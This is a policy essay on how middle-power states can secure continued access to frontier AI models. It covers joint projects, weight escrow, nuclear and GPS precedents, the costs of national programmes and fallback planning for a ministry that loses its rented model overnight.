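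Joint projects would give states a share in the model from the start. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or acquire advanced systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty-based laboratory with a built-in mechanism for dividing the benefits among members. The laboratory's researchers would have to pass security checks, since every member state would bring in people who could leak the work.

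### What could make a promise hold

Several devices could make a promise firmer, but most of them also make it harder to stop someone from misusing the AI.

| Device | What it secures | How it can fail | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stored in the recipient state | Use of the current model | The leader withholds later models | Theft, and misuse that the leader can't stop |
| Joint ownership | Votes and a legal claim to the model | The host country blocks access | More people who can leak it |
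| Mutual dependence on chips and materials | A way to retaliate | One side finds a substitute | Disputes that spread to other industries |
| Published criteria | Advance notice of who qualifies | The leader rewrites them | Unsuitable users who qualify on paper |
| Penalties | A cost for breaking the promise | The prize outgrows the penalty | Pressure to keep serving a dangerous user |

A recipient state's access to a model is most secure when it has the weights, but it would still fall behind, like any user of open weights, if the leader supplied no newer ones. The leader could reduce the risk of misuse by encrypting the weights so that they run only on chips with built-in controls. But whoever held the key could then switch the model off, so the recipient would be almost as dependent as it would be without the weights.

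A neutral third party could hold the key to a frontier model in escrow. Software buyers already use escrow arrangements in which an outside agent keeps a program's source code and releases it if the supplier goes out of business. The agent for a frontier model would have to resist pressure from the world's most powerful governments, and it could not take the key back after releasing it.

Joint ownership works best if the owners also control the computers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends that middle powers train a frontier model together and avoid using computers in non-member states. It argues that each of these countries must otherwise either depend on foreign AI or be weaker without it. Training costs the same however many countries use the model, so partners can split the bill. The paper projects that the leading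 computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, or about $2 billion each for ten equal partners. The plan gives members guaranteed access without a promise from either superpower, but they would have to trust whichever member hosted the computers.

Two uranium companies show how sharing access can go wrong. In 1975 Iran acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, which enriched uranium in France, along with a right to part of its output. After Iran's revolution in 1979, Iran and France disputed the deal, and Iran never received any enriched uranium, although it remained a shareholder. Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up in the early 1970s, put plants in all three countries and still operates. But Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, where they helped the country build nuclear weapons.

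States that depend on each other can retaliate without a court or a treaty. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earth metals, which American industry needs. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan later that month, China suspended those controls for a year and the United States suspended some of its own restrictions on Chinese companies. Neither side needed to trust the other, because each could reimpose its measures. But both are looking for substitutes for the other's supplies, and a leader with much better AI might find them first. The Netherlands' leverage through the chip-equipment maker ASML could last longer.

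Published criteria prevent arbitrary refusals only until the leading state changes them. For example, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported November's new licence requirements for five countries three days before they took effect. A treaty would be harder to change, but American presidents have withdrawn from treaties, and Congress can override one with a later law.

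Penalties only work if someone can detect a breach and punish the leader for it. Justen suggests holding a large sum in escrow that would go to the other side if the leader defaulted. A recipient could easily tell that its service had stopped, but not that the leader was keeping a better model for itself. The December encryption findings, for instance, came from models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews one treaty proposal under which members would restrict trade in AI products with states that lacked a safety certificate. That could put real pressure on a small country, but members would be much more reluctant to stop trading with the country that made the best models.

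Emergencies are another difficulty. Any sensible agreement would let the supplier suspend a model that had become dangerous, and the US government cited danger as the reason for its order against Fable 5 in June. An agreement with that exception would have allowed the order, but without it Anthropic would have had to keep serving foreigners even if the model really was a cyber weapon. An independent panel could decide whether an emergency was real, though probably not within the 90 minutes Anthropic reportedly had.

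### Atoms for Peace and India's test

Amodei compared his offer to Atoms for Peace, the closest precedent for sharing a technology with both civilian and military uses. President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953 that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but governments gave it little material, and countries mostly shared through direct deals with each other. The United States supplied dozens of countries with research reactors and fuel, published formerly secret research, and trained thousands of foreign scientists.

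India got a research reactor called CIRUS from Canada and the heavy water to run it from the United States. It promised to use both peacefully but accepted no international inspection of the reactor. CIRUS began operating in 1960. India then built a plant to extract plutonium from the used fuel, using a method the United States had published. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. The government described this as a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise. That claim was less far-fetched then than it sounds now, because the United States had been testing nuclear explosives for digging and gas extraction.

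The aftermath also tested the suppliers' promises. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The United States had agreed in writing in 1963 to supply fuel for 30 years to a power station at Tarapur, which international inspectors did visit. In 1978 Congress prohibited nuclear exports to countries that didn't open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, a condition that wasn't in the 1963 agreement. American deliveries ended a few years later, less than 20 years into the agreement. India kept the power station running because France took over as supplier under a 1982 arrangement.

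The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was a more formal bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. India never joined, so its test didn't break the treaty.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives members a right to use nuclear energy but doesn't oblige any supplier to sell them a particular reactor. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed a group that restricted sales of the most sensitive equipment. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual rules, although India had nuclear weapons and still hadn't signed the treaty. Members can also leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea joined in 1985, announced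 its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Still, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better than many people feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty's offer of civilian technology deserves only part of the credit, because US protection of allies and the cost of building a bomb also kept the number down.

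AI would be harder than nuclear technology to share under inspection. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and reactors are hard to move. But someone can copy a model's weights in secret, and the same model can write software for a hospital or for an attack on one. Renting out the model instead of sharing its weights would allow some inspection, but it would give the renting state no firm guarantee of access.

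In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby proposes a bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, in which the United States and China would help supply AI to all countries that agreed not to release dangerous models openly. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, replies that Beijing regards arms control as a trick Washington used to defeat the Soviet Union, and that China joined the treaty only in 1992. But he thinks rivals can cooperate on narrow safety problems, as when American and Soviet experts quietly discussed locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Mallaby's plan would make China one of the suppliers, so China would keep building its own AI even if the plan worked.

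### What governments had offered by late 2026

The US government's main offer is the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models, security and applications. The packages exclude Chinese companies and technology (Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026)). Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration (2026). In November the department chose the first 33 packages and invited companies to apply, from the end of the month, for help with particular foreign deals (Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), in Chinese).

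The US AI export programme makes few commitments, all to sellers. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, a chosen package "may receive" diplomatic support, priority in export licensing and referrals for finance. A foreign buyer gets whatever its contract provides, and the Commerce Department could still order the supplier to stop. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) also worry that the government will just approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

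Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, makes a broader offer. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The text names no model, quantity or deadline and sets no penalty. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the group by June. Bean supports the initiative but found few tangible results. Many of these governments' citizens lost access to Fable 5 that month. When a reporter asked about the cut-off, a State Department representative said that American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026)).

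The United States has also made exceptions for itself. CEPA's *Pax Silica* quotes the technology analyst Pablo Chavez, who objects that it asked its partners to coordinate export controls while allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee. Partners that lose sales by following American rules may wonder how long those rules will last.

Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, thinks the damage to trust could last for years. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one programme didn't apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. The government later released more information and added safeguards for foreigners, yet Europe's highest court has since struck down two agreements on sending personal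 data to the United States.

The firmest American offers so far involve chips. In November the United States agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Chips in a Qatari data centre are harder to withdraw than an online account and could run open models from any country, but Qatar would still need American permission to replace them.

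China's formal offers are no more binding. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China included "shared benefits" among its principles and, according to Dennis and colleagues, promised to help poorer countries with infrastructure and access to AI products. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, but such resolutions don't oblige anyone to help. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. None of these offers gave another state an enforceable right to Chinese models or chips.

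In practice, China shares most through its companies' open models, which users can keep without relying on any promise.

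## Fallbacks short of building frontier models, and what they cost

No government has given another an enforceable right to frontier AI, so a state that relies on foreign models could lose access at short notice. It can build its own models, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, or prepare for the loss. Preparing costs hundreds of millions at most, because the state only has to keep its essential services running on weaker AI.

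### The price of a frontier programme

Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of training a frontier model in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a state that paid for one frontier model would soon have to pay much more for the next.

A developer also needs computers to run experiments, to run the AI agents that write its software, and to serve customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023.

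Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, or about $8.5 billion a year over the life of the buildings and equipment. The yearly figure assumes that a big American cloud company owns the site. It would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years.

Just after the June order against Fable 5, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimated that a group of allied democracies would have to spend roughly $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier from scratch.

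| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in data centres drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as cheaper electricity for industry | 80 |
| Staff, including seven founders on packages worth hundreds of millions each | 65 |
| Renting computers until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
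| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

Leicht warns that his figures for chips and data centres could be well off, though he trusts the order of magnitude. They look reasonable. They imply about $50 billion per gigawatt, a third more than Epoch AI's figure, but he expects newcomers to pay a premium. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists OpenAI's Stargate programme at $500 billion for just over 9 gigawatts, or about $55 billion per gigawatt.

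Leicht thinks the large democracies other than the United States could afford this together, but he doubts they will pay. In an interview with Reed that month, he said probably no treasury would happily borrow its share for a speculative venture with no clear customers. Washington could block the chips and the coding agents, retaliate in trade and intelligence sharing, or offer one member a private deal to leave. Leicht expects every six months of delay to add about $100 billion, which would already bring the price to $600 billion.

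His first choice is still to import American AI. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies is the race these states can compete in and even lead.

### Whether a shared project could be cheaper

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, is more hopeful. It compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training a model, and then each could run its own copy under its own laws. European states have pooled their resources before, to study particle physics at CERN and to build Airbus aircraft.

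According to the essay, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers also come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who have moved to California, and a shared project would have to lure them back. Leicht's $65 billion for staff suggests how much that might cost.

Supporters and critics of a shared project disagree about how much money it would need. The multinational blueprint described earlier estimated that the leading computing cluster of 2028 would cost $20.6 billion. At its current rate, Anthropic would spend that much on computing in about six months. Supporters point to DeepSeek and Mistral as proof that clever design can make up for smaller budgets. Leicht answers that the low costs reported for Chinese models cover only the final training run. Anthropic's spending supports his point, although part of that money pays for serving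 customers, which a public project could postpone.

Europe's record gives little sign that governments would pay even the lower price. In early 2025 the European Union set out to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories", its name for very large AI data centres. When it invited bids in July 2026, it offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) therefore recommends a narrower joint effort on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where customers care who controls the system. Even that would probably cost several hundred billion dollars, and Brookings concedes that the most likely public sources could supply only tens of billions.

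### Measures that cost less

Leicht dismisses a national model that trails the frontier as an answer to American control. He argues that a model several months behind won't help if Washington withholds the best AI and that AI is decisive, and that importing is better if Washington doesn't withhold it. But he leaves out the 19 days in June when foreign users lost access to the best public model. A weaker model would be useful during an interruption like that, even if it couldn't replace American AI permanently.

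Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the cost of four measures that states without frontier developers can afford. The first four rows of the table use their figures, which are rough orders of magnitude. They don't estimate costs for the other three measures.

| Measure | Cost | Failure it covers | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computers running stored weights | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a hosted model | Supply of newer models and chips |
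| Legal control of data, with power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data | Loss of the service |
| Adapted national models | Under $10 million each | Languages and needs the market neglects | Flaws in the original model |
| Testing and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use models | Well-hidden flaws |
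| A second supplier in another state | Integration and repeated testing | One supplier or government refusing service | Both refusing at once |
| Contract terms | Negotiation, perhaps a higher price | Sudden retirement of a model or price rises | Government orders |
| Bargaining power from scarce goods | Risk of retaliation | A producer's decision to deny access | A producer willing to bear the cost |

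Epoch AI's data-centre figures provide a rough check on the first row. They imply an upfront cost of about $38 million per megawatt. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which would draw roughly 80 kilowatts and so cost about $3 million. A five-megawatt site would cost $190 million and hold about 60 such installations. A small site would cost more per megawatt than the giant one Epoch AI modelled, but the total still falls within Woodward and Rogoyski's range.

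The state should download the weights before it needs them, because a government could close the website that distributes them. It also needs enough chips to run them, and Brookings suggests that middle powers buy and store advanced chips together. Stored chips become slower relative to new ones, but the state can keep using them without anyone's permission.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, as well as an open-weight fallback. Pairing an American supplier with a Chinese one protects against an order from Washington that stops every American company from providing service, and a non-aligned state can do this most easily. An American ally may strain its diplomatic relations by doing so, because Chatham House warns that using suppliers from rival blocs can make all of them suspicious. Brookings describes a draft State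 Department letter, seen by Reuters in August, that told partners they couldn't combine the American-led Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with it. The letter was apparently aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could also cover a joint project among middle powers.

France's Mistral is a politically easier second supplier, but its models are weaker. Brookings also notes that the company relies increasingly on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's money, so Washington might still be able to pressure it.

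A government can find out how good its fallback is by testing it. DeepSeek reported far better results for V4 Pro than US government testers did, so a ministry that relied on DeepSeek's results would expect too much of the model in an emergency.

A national model can be worth having even if it is far from the frontier. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that the adapted model translates these documents better than a version of Meta's Llama. Ticino needed only a good translator it could control, so the model didn't have to find software flaws or prove theorems.

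*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of Britain's Foundation Model Taskforce, argues for spending more. It proposes that state-backed laboratories improve on the best open models and leave frontier development to the Americans. The laboratories' models would always be available, and American companies would have less power over a customer with a decent alternative. The essay cites the World Bank's 1969 advice that South Korea not make steel, because the country had no iron ore reserves and little domestic demand. By 1981 the Bank described South Korea's steelmaker, POSCO, as the most efficient in the world.

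That precedent is encouraging, but a steel mill stays useful for decades, while a laboratory has to replace its model every few months. The author doubts that open models can keep up with closed ones, which supports the case for a national laboratory but also suggests how hard its job would be.

Contract terms are cheap but protect against fewer risks. A supplier can promise to give notice before it retires a model and to help the customer move to another, but not to disobey its own government. Chatham House recommends reserving money and agreeing terms with another supplier in advance, so that a ministry doesn't have to begin a long tender when it loses access.

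### Whether chokepoints give leverage

A state with something scarce to sell can also try to deter the producer from cutting it off. Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* advises such states to look for industries that AI makes more valuable, such as robotics, precision manufacturing and chipmaking equipment. If AI designs new medicines and machines faster than American factories can make them, the United States will want allies that can help make them. The state would buy only enough domestic computing capacity for its most important uses of AI.

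Using supply chains to bargain has a poor record so far. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht's estimate, points out that even ASML's monopoly in advanced chipmaking machines gave the Netherlands almost no leverage. The monopoly mainly attracted American pressure, because Washington could retaliate in security, finance and trade. The reply proposes that middle powers bargain for access together, pooling strengths such as Dutch machines, South Korean memory chips, Japanese equipment, and Canadian and Norwegian energy. If the coalition broke up, the breakup would come before its members had spent $500 billion on a joint model.

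*Against Comparative Advantage* is sceptical of withholding components, because doing so helps only a state that can endure the US response. Brookings thinks even the threat would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Leicht's own frontier project would use the same leverage to maintain its supply of American chips, so the coalition could hardly use it to demand access to American models as well. I think these strengths are more useful as a reason for Washington to treat a country well in ordinary times than as a means of coercion in a crisis.

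### A ministry loses its model overnight

Suppose a welfare ministry rents a leading American model. Staff use it to sort and translate letters, check benefit claims for missing documents and get answers to their own questions. AI agents built on the model maintain the ministry's software. One evening the supplier receives a government order, and every request after that returns an error.

The ministry can recover by morning only if it has prepared. All its programs should send their requests through a single gateway, a piece of software the ministry controls. An engineer can then redirect the requests to another model by changing one setting, whereas programs that connect directly to the supplier would each need changing and testing. The fallback model must already be running on the ministry's own servers or another government department's. The ministry also needs its own copies of any files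 and instructions it kept with the supplier. Any model the supplier had customised for it is lost.

Different models respond differently to the same instructions, so staff should test the fallback on old cases with known answers before they need it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regularly practising the switch between models. Organisations that embed one model deeply and don't prepare can take months to replace it. The Pentagon needed about seven months to stop using Claude, even with other American suppliers available.

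There probably won't be enough computing power for everyone. In this invented example, the ministry's servers can handle 40 per cent of its normal load.

| Task | Share of normal load | What happens on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Checking benefit claims | 15% | Continues in full |
| Sorting and translating letters | 20% | Continues in full, partly at night |
| Staff questions | 15% | Only urgent ones |
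| Software agents | 50% | Nearly all stop |

The claims and letters take up 35 of the 40 points, leaving 5 for everything else. Someone has to set these priorities beforehand, or a few programming agents could use up all the capacity while benefit claims pile up.

Quality also falls, most of all in long tasks. Suppose the rented model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and the fallback 97 per cent. On a one-step task, such as deciding which office should receive a letter, few people would notice the difference. If an agent must get 20 steps right, its chance of success is 82 per cent with the rented model (0.99²⁰) and 54 per cent with the fallback (0.97²⁰). People would have to check the fallback's work more often or do it themselves.

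The ministry's security team would lose the most if it had been using the rented model to look for unknown software flaws, since open models are much worse at exploiting flaws than the best closed ones. Sorting alerts and installing patches would continue much as before. If the order lasted a few weeks, claimants might not notice. After a year the ministry would have a growing backlog of software repairs, and attackers might have better models than its defenders.

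### What Britain and the Emirates have bought

Most national AI programmes reduce one kind of dependence but leave another. CNAS tracks 184 of them. About 70 per cent of the infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner in April 2026, and about 63 per cent did in August. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner involved an American company, so about half of all infrastructure and model projects still had an American partner. About 40 per cent of the model projects train models from scratch, but CNAS finds that all of these models lag far behind the frontier.

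Britain has spent mainly on fallbacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a £2 billion plan to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Capacity grew roughly tenfold in the first year, and much of the increase came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI draws about five megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British companies is using it to build an open-weight national model. In April 2026, the government also began investing £500 million in domestic AI firms.

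These projects give Britain computers, skilled people and a model to fall back on, but they couldn't keep Fable 5 running in June. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is chiefly diplomatic. The autumn dispute over Britain's AI testers supports their conclusion, because a minister's lobbying reportedly helped to end it.

The United Arab Emirates tied itself as closely as possible to the American AI industry. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It developed its own open-weight Falcon models and agreed with the United States on a campus of up to five gigawatts. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Chatham House considers that the Emirates negotiated from strength, since it had capital and energy that American companies wanted.

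The Emirates got chips and data centres sooner than it otherwise could have, but its access to models was still interrupted. Its users lost Fable 5 along with everyone else, and in September they couldn't rent Mythos 5.1. The limits on working with China also make it harder to use a Chinese supplier as a second source, although an Emirati model, K2-Think, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Even Abu Dhabi's $3.5 billion "sovereign" government cloud uses Nvidia's chips and is operated by Oracle, an American company.

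### GPS and Galileo

The Emirates and Britain are close partners of the United States, yet both pay for some independence. Satellite navigation shows that this is normal. The United States lets anyone use its Global Positioning System (GPS) for free, but until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. It then stopped, but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis.

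Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the possibility of being denied GPS was enough to make others build substitutes. Russia restored its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Europe built Galileo, although most of the countries that paid for it were American allies. Galileo's first services began in December 2016, after 17 years and at a cost of more than €10 billion.

The substitutes for GPS have helped everyone, because most new phones can use several systems at once. Europe built Galileo in case it lost GPS, but when Galileo itself failed for about a week in July 2019, these phones carried on with GPS and the other systems.

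If the precedent holds for AI, allies will pay for substitutes even if the United States usually keeps its word. The CNAS index includes projects from 67 countries, which is consistent with this. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even harder to believe, because private companies own the models and answer to shareholders as well as to their government.

But the costs are so different that most states will probably build much less than Europe did. Galileo cost about €600 million a year, while Leicht's project would cost $125 billion a year, roughly 200 times as much. A navigation satellite lasts more than a decade, and a position accurate to a few metres is still useful by then, whereas a frontier model falls behind in months. Russia could afford to restore GLONASS, but it has no frontier AI developer. China built BeiDou and also trains its own frontier models, as expected of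 a rival that can't count on American services in a crisis.

Middle powers also have an option with AI that they didn't have with satellite navigation, which is to download K3 and run it for a few million dollars. This partial substitute costs much less than Galileo, though a full one would cost much more. The producer also has more to lose when users switch. GPS was free, so the United States lost no sales when Europeans began using Galileo, but an American AI company loses revenue whenever a foreign ministry moves its work to its own servers.
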